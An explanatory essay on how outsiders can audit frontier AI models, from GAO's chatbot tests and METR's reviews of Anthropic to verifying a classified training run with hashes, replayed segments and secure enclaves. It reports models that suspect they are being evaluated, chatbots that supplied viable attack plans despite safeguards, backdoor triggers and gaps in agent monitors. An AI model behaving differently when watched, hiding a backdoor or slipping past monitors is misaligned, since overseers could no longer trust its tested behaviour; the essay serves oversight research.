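Suppose a secret site has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of their maximum. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The total is:

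**100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations**

That is about three times the old American threshold and 31 times the European one.

An outsider would not normally know the number of chips but might estimate it from the site's electricity use. If each chip, with its share of the other computer equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts, and cooling and other losses add 20 per cent, then each chip accounts for 1.8 kilowatts. An analyst who learned that the site used 180 megawatts could divide by 1.8 kilowatts to get an estimate of 100,000 chips.

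In practice the analyst would be unsure of every figure. If the power per chip could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 kilowatts, the same 180 megawatts would supply 75,000 to 150,000 chips. If the run lasted 60 to 120 days and the chips achieved 30 to 50 per cent of their maximum speed, the total could be from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The highest estimate is almost seven times the lowest, even assuming that the chips' maximum speed is known exactly. But all these estimates exceed the old American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the analyst could still say that the site was capable of a run above it.

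The analyst would also need to know how much electricity the site actually uses. Satellite pictures of cooling equipment or a substation show roughly how much it could use. A half-empty building may have as large a substation as a full one, and a secret project may share a site with ordinary commercial customers.

The method is better at ruling things out. A site that can draw no more than 10 megawatts can run about 5,600 of these chips, which would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A claim that the site had completed a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in that time would be false unless its chips were much more efficient or the run was split across other sites as well.

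### Why the size of a site reveals so little else

A secret training method could make one project's model much more capable than another's trained on the same chips, and an outsider could not detect the difference even by measuring electricity use perfectly. A training run can also fail to produce anything useful.

Scale also doesn't show what the chips are for. The officials who described the reported $9 billion request said the spy agencies needed the chips to use models that companies had already trained. But if each chip cost between $45,000 and $90,000, including its share of the building and equipment, $9 billion would buy 100,000 to 200,000 of them, enough for the training run in the example. Someone who knew only the sum might have concluded that the agencies were building a frontier model of their own.

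The opposite mistake, missing a classified training run, is at least as likely, because the training that the Pentagon discussed in March could be much smaller than a frontier run. If training a copy of an existing model on secret data took 1 per cent of the computation in the example, a thousand chips could do it in 90 days using 1.8 megawatts. Someone monitoring the power supply of a large data centre could easily overlook that, even though the resulting model might contain military secrets or be able to choose targets.

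Safety also depends on facts that electricity bills don't show, such as what the training data contained, how the model behaved in tests and whether staff acted on warnings. To learn these, somebody has to test the model or read its training records, as outside evaluators already do at some AI companies.

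## What reviewers of company AI models learn at each level of access

AI companies keep their training methods, internal tests and newest models secret from competitors. Reviewers gain access by signing a contract rather than obtaining a clearance, but like the physicists who studied beam weapons, they may see far more than they can publish. Audits of these companies are the closest public evidence of what an audit of a classified AI model could achieve.

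### Testing chatbots as an ordinary customer

In spring 2026 GAO tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT without telling the companies that make them. GAO usually reviews government bodies, but Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it how people might misuse commercial AI. The trade news site MeriTalk reports that GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose the four chatbots. GAO then randomly assigned two to a scenario about an attack with explosives and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. Investigators ran one test on each chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

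The investigators used black-box testing, sending requests and reading the answers without seeing the models' weights or training records. They met some resistance from all four chatbots, such as refused requests or suspended accounts, but still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They combined this information with outside sources and their own experience to write plans. After consulting experts, they concluded that the plans were largely viable.

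The test showed that the safeguards can fail, since one failure is enough to establish that, but it provides little evidence of how often they fail. If each chatbot had only an even chance of failing such a test, all four would still fail one time in 16. The test also could not show which company's safeguards were best, because any difference between two chatbots might have come from the scenario, the investigator or luck. Anthropic said that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons, and GAO agreed.

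Anthropic also objected that GAO had not measured what somebody could plan without a chatbot, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added. This is a fair criticism, especially as the investigators had contributed their own knowledge. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details in the plans came from. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had eventually provided information somebody could use in an attack.

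GAO withheld the prompts and did not name the chatbots in its detailed findings. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent readers from repeating the tests. By the time GAO released its report on 18 November, all four companies said their products had improved. Without the prompts, nobody can check OpenAI's statement that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts behind three answers that had fallen short of its policies.

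GAO didn't need any company's permission to run these tests, because anyone can open an account with a commercial chatbot. A model on a classified network has no public accounts, so auditors would need the agency's consent even for a test this shallow.

### When a model suspects a test

A second weakness of black-box testing is that the model may suspect it is being tested, which matters most when auditors want to know how it behaves when nobody is watching. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gives an example. In 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

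Suppose an auditor gives such a model 1,000 opportunities to cheat, and it never does. If those scenarios fairly represented real use, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that the model would cheat less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. But if the model considered the possibility that it was being tested in 960 of the scenarios, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't. From those 40 alone, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate was below about 7 per cent.

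Even those 40 may mislead, because a model can detect signs of a test without writing this down. Running more scenarios of the same kind would not help much, just as extra documents do not help when officials choose them all the same way.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still act as it otherwise would, and the 96 per cent figure does not measure how often suspicion changed a model's behaviour. But an auditor who sees only behaviour in tests cannot rule out such a change, so good behaviour is weaker evidence than it used to be. This problem affects GAO's finding less, because information that helps an attacker is dangerous whatever the model suspected when it supplied it.

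The institute had already looked at the wider problem. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, considered how AI systems might become harder to audit before release, to monitor in use and to investigate after an incident. Their work drew on 25 interviews with experts, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

Auditors can look for evidence that does not depend on staged tests, such as a model's training history or records of how it behaved in real work. They can get this evidence only from the company.

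### Checking a company's own report

One way to use confidential evidence is for the company to write its own assessment and an outsider to check it. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has done such checks for Anthropic several times.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave the reviewers an unredacted copy (METR 2026). METR's full review lists the evidence they used. Some was public, including METR's own measurements of the length of tasks the model could complete. The non-public evidence included a version of the report with five extra passages.

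A second review, in May, was more critical. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's February risk report adequately supported its conclusion about the dangers of using AI to automate AI research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the argument left out one way AI could substantially speed up research.

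A reader could follow these objections without seeing the raw answers. The rest of the evidence was harder to judge because, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and survey results that Anthropic only summarised. METR had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave the details out.

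METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, opens with a more useful statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This resembles George Pake's assurance that no secret information would invalidate the physicists' basic findings on beam weapons.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

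METR could not give that assurance about its next major report, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI helps to build better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone is prepared for them.

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by thezvi on an AI commentary blog, quotes METR's list of what it received. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation, records of how much more efficient its training methods had become, staff surveys and internal analyses. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded some particularly sensitive subjects. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

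METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures progress by models' scores on benchmarks. By that measure, progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

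Access to unreleased models made a difference. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer models. Three of these had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The blogger points out that somebody who looked only at released models could have argued this.

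METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure.

The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's. Both figures could be true. If AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45 per cent unchanged, the whole job takes about half as long, and the unchanged work takes up most of that time.

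METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence of a significant one. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. This is a reason to give reviewers long access, since a team that left after three weeks might have published one of the earlier views.

### What Anthropic removed

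METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The agreement also let METR tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. METR's statement on this, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, describes a table in the report that lists important evidence METR could discuss and important evidence it could not. METR says that the table or the surrounding text covers every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though it could not describe some of them clearly without revealing the redacted information.

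This partial index of the missing evidence shows a reader where the gaps are, which GAO's 1986 report on the X-ray laser often failed to do, but it cannot fully show what the evidence would have supported. METR wrote that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. An informed outsider might therefore have reached a different estimate from the same evidence. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

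Readers of the physicists' report could at least follow its main argument. In METR's case, a large part of the argument was itself secret, so METR's readers have to take much more on trust.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons could be sound. The second is close to the case for classifying a weapon design, since the information might increase the danger that the reviewers were assessing. But Anthropic, not an independent referee, decided which passages to redact, and it also stood to gain from keeping its methods secret.

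### The dispute over Anthropic's August report

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had said about automated research in its August risk report. METR read the public version, a private version and other non-public data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

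The published numbers do not settle this dispute. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR's estimate of a doubling instead compares the present pace with the past one. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, as in METR's central figures, the pace without the additional help from AI would have been 1.2. Research was then moving about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without that help, which is still less than double.

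The dates also differ, since the August report covered events up to 15 July, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, while METR's main estimate was for October. METR may still be right that the August report gave too low an impression, because its criticism concerned the report as a whole and it had read confidential data that readers of the two public documents cannot see. Those readers can still learn that a reviewer with deep access disagreed with the company and was able to say so.

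### Four levels of assurance

GAO's investigators and METR's researchers both conducted outside reviews, but they had very different access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
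| AAL-1 | Non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly whether a particular AI system has the properties claimed for it | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | The same, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
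| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | That there has been no deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and in how much the auditor has to take on trust. A company could hand over thousands of files but leave out the one that mattered, and an auditor who relies on the company to find the files would not notice. The auditor therefore needs an independent way to confirm that the records are complete and genuine.

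GAO's chatbot test does not fit on the scale, because Brundage and colleagues define auditing as work based on deep, secure access to non-public information. METR's assessment of Anthropic is hard to place. METR had much of the access that AAL-2 calls for, including computation records and staff interviews, but it examined only the speed of research, whereas an AAL-2 audit covers risks across the company. METR also relied on Anthropic's staff to collect much of the data, so it could not have ruled out a determined deception, though nothing suggests there was one.

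The focus on the whole company is one of the proposal's strengths. A model can cause harm inside a company before its release, and testing the model alone would not show whether thieves could steal it or whether managers ignored warnings. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises in 2026 in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents internally, and found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Ordinary customers could not have found these vulnerabilities because they never interact with the monitoring systems.

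### Cost, leaks and dependence

Deep audits take a lot of time from both the reviewers and the company. METR needed 11 weeks to study one question at one company, and two of Anthropic's most knowledgeable researchers met its team frequently and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for it. Few organisations could do the same for every leading developer. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but that money has to cover all its work.

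Brundage and colleagues answer that not every developer needs the same level of audit. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 only for the companies closest to the state of the art. They would also automate parts of the work. An audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models, so they suggest continuous checks on what changes quickly and deeper reviews of what changes slowly, such as management. This would make each audit more useful, but it probably would not make auditing cheap. They also worry that expanding the profession rapidly would lower its quality, and they want an official body to inspect the auditors.

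The companies worry mainly about leaks. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Earlier that year, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later somebody systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but a small non-profit that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target.

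Auditors can reduce the risk of leaks by leaving secret material with the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only some members of a team should read the most sensitive material, on company premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI model could also summarise or analyse material that the company will not show outsiders, though the auditor would then have to trust its output. They point out that financial auditors and security testers already handle confidential information under controlled terms. The theft of a model would be more serious than the theft of a set of accounts, so the comparison is stronger for documents than for model weights.

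The third objection is that auditors depend on the companies they judge. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it acknowledges on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them. A reviewer that publishes an unwelcome finding may fear the company will not invite it back.

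*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient reviewer, and wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. Its many contributors include three people from METR and others from organisations that assess or insure AI systems, which could gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to examine its estimates of demand carefully, but it does not weaken the case for disclosure and waiting periods.

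METR's record is somewhat reassuring. It criticised Anthropic's February report in May and still received what it called unprecedented access in August. By mid-October, six of its employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, under an arrangement separate from the assessment of research speed. They still could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

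That arrangement has better terms for readers than the November report did. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material. Other reviewers have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. One company's treatment of one well-known reviewer is also weak evidence of how the industry will behave, particularly if a reviewer finds something that would delay a profitable product.

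### What a reader can check

The conclusions in METR's November report differ greatly in how much trust they require.

| METR's conclusion | What a reader can check | What the reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The scores of released models | The scores of unreleased models |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast overall | That the benchmark estimate is close to this | How METR weighed the redacted evidence |
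| AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up | Very little | The internal data and interviews |
| No significant bottleneck is visible for the next 12 months | Whether progress does slow down | The redacted analysis |
| Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration | The wording of the public report | The private version and other internal data |

A reader can also check METR's reasoning about the weaknesses of its own evidence. METR warned that the benchmark index may exaggerate progress on ordinary work because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify. It added that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more remarkable than it is. A reader can understand both points without confidential data, but would need such data to estimate how large the error might be.

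If Anthropic later releases the models for which METR saw only scores, outsiders can test them to see whether the scores were about right, much as cryptographers could examine Skipjack after the NSA published it. That would not confirm the estimate of how much AI had contributed to the research, because outsiders cannot tell from the finished models who or what did the work.

Somebody else could instead read the unredacted report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies publish a shortened version of each audit and give the full text to their boards and, in some cases, to regulators. The blogger who quoted METR's list of evidence wants Congress to get the full report, by subpoena if necessary. The public would still not see the hidden evidence, but would no longer depend on METR alone to interpret it.

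## The access auditors would need to assess a classified training run

METR could study Anthropic's research because the company invited it to. Suppose instead that an American intelligence agency has trained a frontier model on its own secret reports, using 100,000 chips for 90 days. The agency tells Congress that the model answers analysts' questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, is safe, and was worth its cost of several billion dollars. It also wants money for a successor ten times as large, and Congress sends auditors to check its claims.

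*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the information that auditors of an AI developer might want into four tiers, from shallowest to deepest: policies and organisation charts; internal reports and system descriptions; interviews, incident records and the outputs of internal tests; and technical material such as logs, code and model evaluations. Deeper access gives better assurance but increases the risk of a leak. Auditors of a classified training run will not need every file, but they will need some evidence from the deepest tiers, because policies show only what staff were supposed to do.

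### Does the model work?

To check the claimed accuracy, the auditors need the model itself and questions that the agency has never seen. They could collect 400 questions that analysts recently worked on and whose answers have since become clear. If the model gets 360 right, its true accuracy on such questions is probably between 87 and 93 per cent.

The questions have to be new because old ones may have been in a model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. It also mentions an AI company that tried 27 private versions of its models on a public ranking and then published the best. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, as in the 400-question test, the best score will be about three points too high by chance.

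Fresh tests avoid both problems, but auditors cannot repeat some tests, such as a six-month trial with working analysts. For those, they need a full list of the agency's evaluations, including failures and tests that staff abandoned. They also need to confirm that the model they tested is the one analysts use.

### Is it safe?

The agency must first say what it means by "safe", preferably in a document it wrote before the tests. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that inspectors may prove that a model meets a technical rule without showing that the rule deals with the danger it is meant to address.

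Fresh tests are weaker evidence on this question, because a model may behave unusually well if it detects signs that it is being tested. The auditors therefore need incident records from training and use, including near misses. They also need an inventory of the training data to check whether the model leaks secrets to users who are not cleared for them. They could use the inventory to pick 1,000 passages from the most restricted reports, then try to extract those passages through an ordinary user's account.

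If the finished model deceives its users, auditors can use checkpoints saved during training to find when the deception began, then look at what the agency was training the model on at the time. They should also be able to inspect the model's internal calculations. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes techniques that need such access, including ways to look for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. An auditor who can only type questions might never find the trigger.

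Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as a warning that a manager dismissed in a meeting. They also help auditors learn which records to request.

### Was it worth the cost, and could the successor work?

The agency had 216 million chip-hours available in the 90 days. If its logs record 130 million for the finished model, the auditors should ask what happened to the other 86 million. Some chips will have been idle or broken, but others may have been used for failed runs that the agency left out of its account. The auditors can then use budgets and contracts to calculate what the hours cost.

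The auditors also need something to compare the model with. They could give the same 400 questions to a commercial model on a classified network and let it look up the same secret reports. If it gets 88 per cent right, the agency has little evidence that its own training run produced a better model than it could have bought.

Whether the successor is feasible is still an open question. The minimum useful evidence would be the agency's dated forecasts from small training runs, including those that proved wrong, and the results that followed. If the agency's forecasts for the present model were badly off, Congress has good reason to doubt its forecasts for a model ten times as large.

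### What could be public and what could be blocked

The table sets out the evidence for this case. The right-hand column assumes that GAO does the audit.

| Evidence | Questions it helps to answer | What could be unclassified | What needs cleared auditors | Access rules that might block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, for fresh tests | Are the results real? Is it safe? | At most a rounded score | Running the model and inspecting its internals | The agency may call the model an analytical technique, which it can generally withhold from GAO |
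| Full evaluation results | Are the results real? Is it safe? | The number of tests and their dates | Questions, answers and failures | The same exclusion, and need-to-know, which the agency decides |
| Saved checkpoints | Is it safe? Are the results real? | Digital fingerprints of the files | The weights | The same as for the model |
| Data inventory | Is it safe? | Broad categories of data | Sources, secrecy markings and samples | Agencies withhold intelligence sources and methods from GAO |
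| Incident records | Is it safe? Is it well run? | Yearly counts by severity | What happened and why | Need-to-know, and a bar on covert action if the incident occurred during one |
| Computing logs | Is it well run? | Total chip-hours, if the site is publicly known | The log of each run | The agency may say that they reveal an intelligence activity |
| Budgets and contracts | Is it well run? | Perhaps the total cost | Individual payments | Agencies can generally withhold intelligence funding from GAO, and only the intelligence committees may review certain CIA payments |
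| Forecasts from small runs | Is the successor feasible? | Whether past forecasts came true | The forecasts and methods | The analytical technique exclusion |
| Staff interviews | All four | General findings without names | The details | In a special access programme, staff may talk only to people on its list |

Almost everything in the unclassified column is a count, a date or a total. Auditors can use these to show that something is missing, but not to answer any of the four questions.

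Most of the obstacles in the last column come from the 2011 directive on GAO's access to intelligence agencies. If a military department outside the intelligence community had trained the model, the directive would not apply, though officials could still refuse to admit auditors to a special access programme. Congress could ask the intelligence community's inspector general to lead the audit. That office has a stronger legal right to the records, but it would need to be able to hire people who know how to test a model.

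### People, rooms and rights

Finding those people may be the hardest practical problem. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared auditing in nine industries and found that public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe and the information was sensitive. The paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in tests of an advanced model's internals. Its rough estimate is that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff to audit civilian AI.

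Auditing one classified run takes far fewer people, but each must have both a security clearance and experience with large models. Someone who already has both may well have worked for the agency or one of its suppliers. To avoid relying on such people, an audit office would have to recruit independent specialists and get them cleared well before it needed them.

The team also needs rooms and computers that the government has accredited for secret work. Repeating 1 per cent of the agency's training run would occupy 1,000 chips for 90 days. If the auditors borrow the agency's own machines, they must trust it not to interfere with the results. They do not need to take away a copy of the model. Tlaie and Farrell describe an arrangement in which testers can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights. Gomez and colleagues list other restrictions, such as a sealed "clean room" and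 limits on how long auditors have access and how much they can retrieve.

Auditors must choose their own samples, or the agency could show them a misleading selection of accurate records. They also need an index of everything the agency withholds. The index should give each item's type, date and size, the reason for withholding it and, if the item is a test, the outcome.

Staff who disagree with their managers need a lawful way to take secret information to a named, cleared auditor without asking permission. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple, with precedents elsewhere, but say their effectiveness is unclear. It depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. In a small programme, managers can easily guess who complained. Auditors can make guessing harder by interviewing everyone, or a random sample, for the same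 length of time.

Finally, auditors need a right to appeal refusals to someone outside the agency who has a clearance and must decide by a deadline. The 2011 directive does not give GAO this right. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares refusing to cooperate with an AI inspection to refusing a financial audit, which itself suggests guilt. Inferring guilt is too harsh for an intelligence agency, which may be protecting a human source. The auditors can instead report that a particular claim is unproven and name the kind of evidence they could not see.

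### Fixing the record during training

Even auditors with full access cannot read all of a frontier model's training data or repeat the whole run. They can still check the records using hashes, which are short strings of characters that software calculates from files. Changing a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. The hash does not reveal the file's contents unless they are easy to guess.

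The agency could give the auditors hashes of its data, settings and checkpoints every day during training. Cryptographers call this a commitment. If the auditors later ask for the checkpoint from day 40, the agency must produce a file that matches that day's hash. A match proves that nobody has altered the file since then, but the agency could have committed to a false record in the first place.

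Shavit's proposal addresses this by getting evidence from the chips. At random moments, built-in software would store a hash of the part of the model's weights in a chip's memory. The agency would then have to produce a training record that led to those weights. It could not swap in other weights beforehand because it could not predict the moment. Shavit calculated that inspecting about 60 chips a year out of 100,000 would give a 90 per cent chance of catching an undeclared run of the order of 10²⁶ operations. That would help auditors find a second model the agency had not mentioned.

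The calculation assumes that the chips have the logging software and that inspectors would notice tampering. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, so the plan includes physical inspections.

Another approach leaves the chips alone and records what passes between the data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would hash all this traffic. Auditors could later pick some hashes and demand the original messages. An optical splitter would let the data centre's operator see everything the device sent to the auditors and confirm that it was only hashes. Nobody has built the device yet, though its designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

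Auditors could use these records to test whether an incident log is complete. Suppose analysts have held ten million conversations with the model and the agency has logged 12 incidents. If one conversation in 1,000 contains an incident that nobody logged, a random sample of 3,200 conversations has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. But if the auditors find none, several thousand unlogged incidents could still exist. Sampling can expose a badly incomplete log, but it will probably miss a single catastrophic event.

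### Repeating parts of the run

Auditors can check a commitment against what the computers did by repeating a small part of the training. They load a checkpoint, train it on the data the agency says it used next, and compare the result with the following checkpoint.

Auditors should choose which segments of the training run to check only after the agency has committed to its records. In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, the choice depends on a random number generated only after the commitment, so the person who did the training cannot predict which segments will be checked and falsify only the others.

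Suppose the agency's run has 10,000 equal segments and the auditors repeat 100 of them. The auditors have a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one false segment if 5 per cent of the segments are false, but only a 1 per cent chance if a single segment is false.

The comparison is also slightly inexact. Chips round numbers, and the order in which they add them can vary, so two runs of the same training gradually diverge even when nobody has cheated. Auditors have to allow for some difference, and a careful cheater could try to hide a small change within that allowance.

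*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that takes less computation and that auditors can apply to every segment. Just after a model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well, and the effect then fades. If the agency says it used certain reports between two checkpoints, the model's predictions of those reports should improve sharply from the first checkpoint to the second. Testing 1 per cent of the data in each segment would take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, the test detected a false history made by joining two separate runs, and another that used invented checkpoints.

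The test cannot find data that the agency left out of its inventory, because the auditors do not know which passages to try. This gap is serious if, for example, the law bars the agency from training on Americans' private messages. Repeating a segment of the training run can reveal undeclared data, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount in a few segments would go undetected.

Liu and Sharma (2026) made more progress on undeclared data in *Training Witnesses*. Their software takes a fingerprint of the model at every step, adds it to a signed chain of records, and repeats a random 1 per cent of steps. On models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it almost always detected undeclared data at the levels that earlier research had found enough to corrupt a model. In these tests, they spread the undeclared data evenly through the run, which makes it easier to detect than data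 concentrated in a few steps.

The system slowed training by at most 19 per cent in its main tests, which used two chips. The same slowdown would lengthen the agency's run from 90 days to 107, but nobody knows whether the figure would hold for 100,000 chips. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter deliberately obscured software. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but an intelligence agency may employ experts in reverse-engineering such software.

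Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving grades, is harder to check. The attempts do not exist until training is under way, so the agency cannot commit to them in advance. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning for this reason, and Shavit leaves it as an open problem. The difficulty matters a great deal for the safety question because developers shape much of a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning.

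Most of these methods also require the auditor to see secret material. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking outsourced training, the auditor receives the checkpoints and data for each repeated segment. An uncleared auditor could not be given this material, but a cleared team could examine it in an accredited room and would see only the segments it had drawn.

### Lessons from warhead inspection

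Arms inspectors have long faced a similar problem. Shavit cites the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors randomly check its missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. A future treaty might require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning its design.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this in *Nature*. Inspectors would fire neutrons through the object at a set of detectors. The pattern of neutrons that got through would reveal the design, so the warhead's owner would secretly load the detectors beforehand with the opposite pattern. If a real warhead lets 600 neutrons reach one detector and 300 reach another, the owner loads them with 400 and 700. Both then read 1,000, and the inspectors learn only that the object matches.

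An owner might try to pass off a fake warhead by loading the detectors to match it. To catch this, the inspectors also test a warhead they already accept as real, and randomly assign a set of detectors to each object. Each round has a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat, and five rounds raise that to 97 per cent.

The method proves that two objects are the same, but the inspectors still need a warhead they have good reason to think is real. AI auditors have an easier version of this problem. They can compare the hash of the model they tested with the hash of the one on a server they choose without warning. If the hashes match, the files are identical, but the auditors still have to confirm that the server uses that file to answer analysts.

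### Tests that release only a score

Trask and colleagues tried a similar idea on a commercial model. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory and issues a signed statement of the software it is running. Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, supplied secret test questions. Both sides could check the signed statement before sending anything. The enclave ran the test, released overall scores and shut down. This kept the questions hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from the evaluators.

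This method would let people without clearances contribute tests to a secret audit. A university laboratory could write questions about dangerous behaviour and learn only the model's overall score, if the agency agreed to release it. The agency would not see the questions, so it could not train the model to pass the test.

The guarantee fails if the chip's manufacturer helps the computer's owner to cheat. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the chip makers not to help it. An intelligence agency would also own the building and could take its time attacking the hardware. Auditors would get stronger evidence by running the test on their own accredited machines. Enclaves are also still small, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges them better suited to single-chip tasks than to checking a whole frontier training run.

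A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of protected hardware to let someone show that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed a test in which a developer commits to its model, the auditor then chooses the questions, and the developer returns a score with a proof that the committed model earned it. They measured the main operations for models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that size, the proof took 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check.

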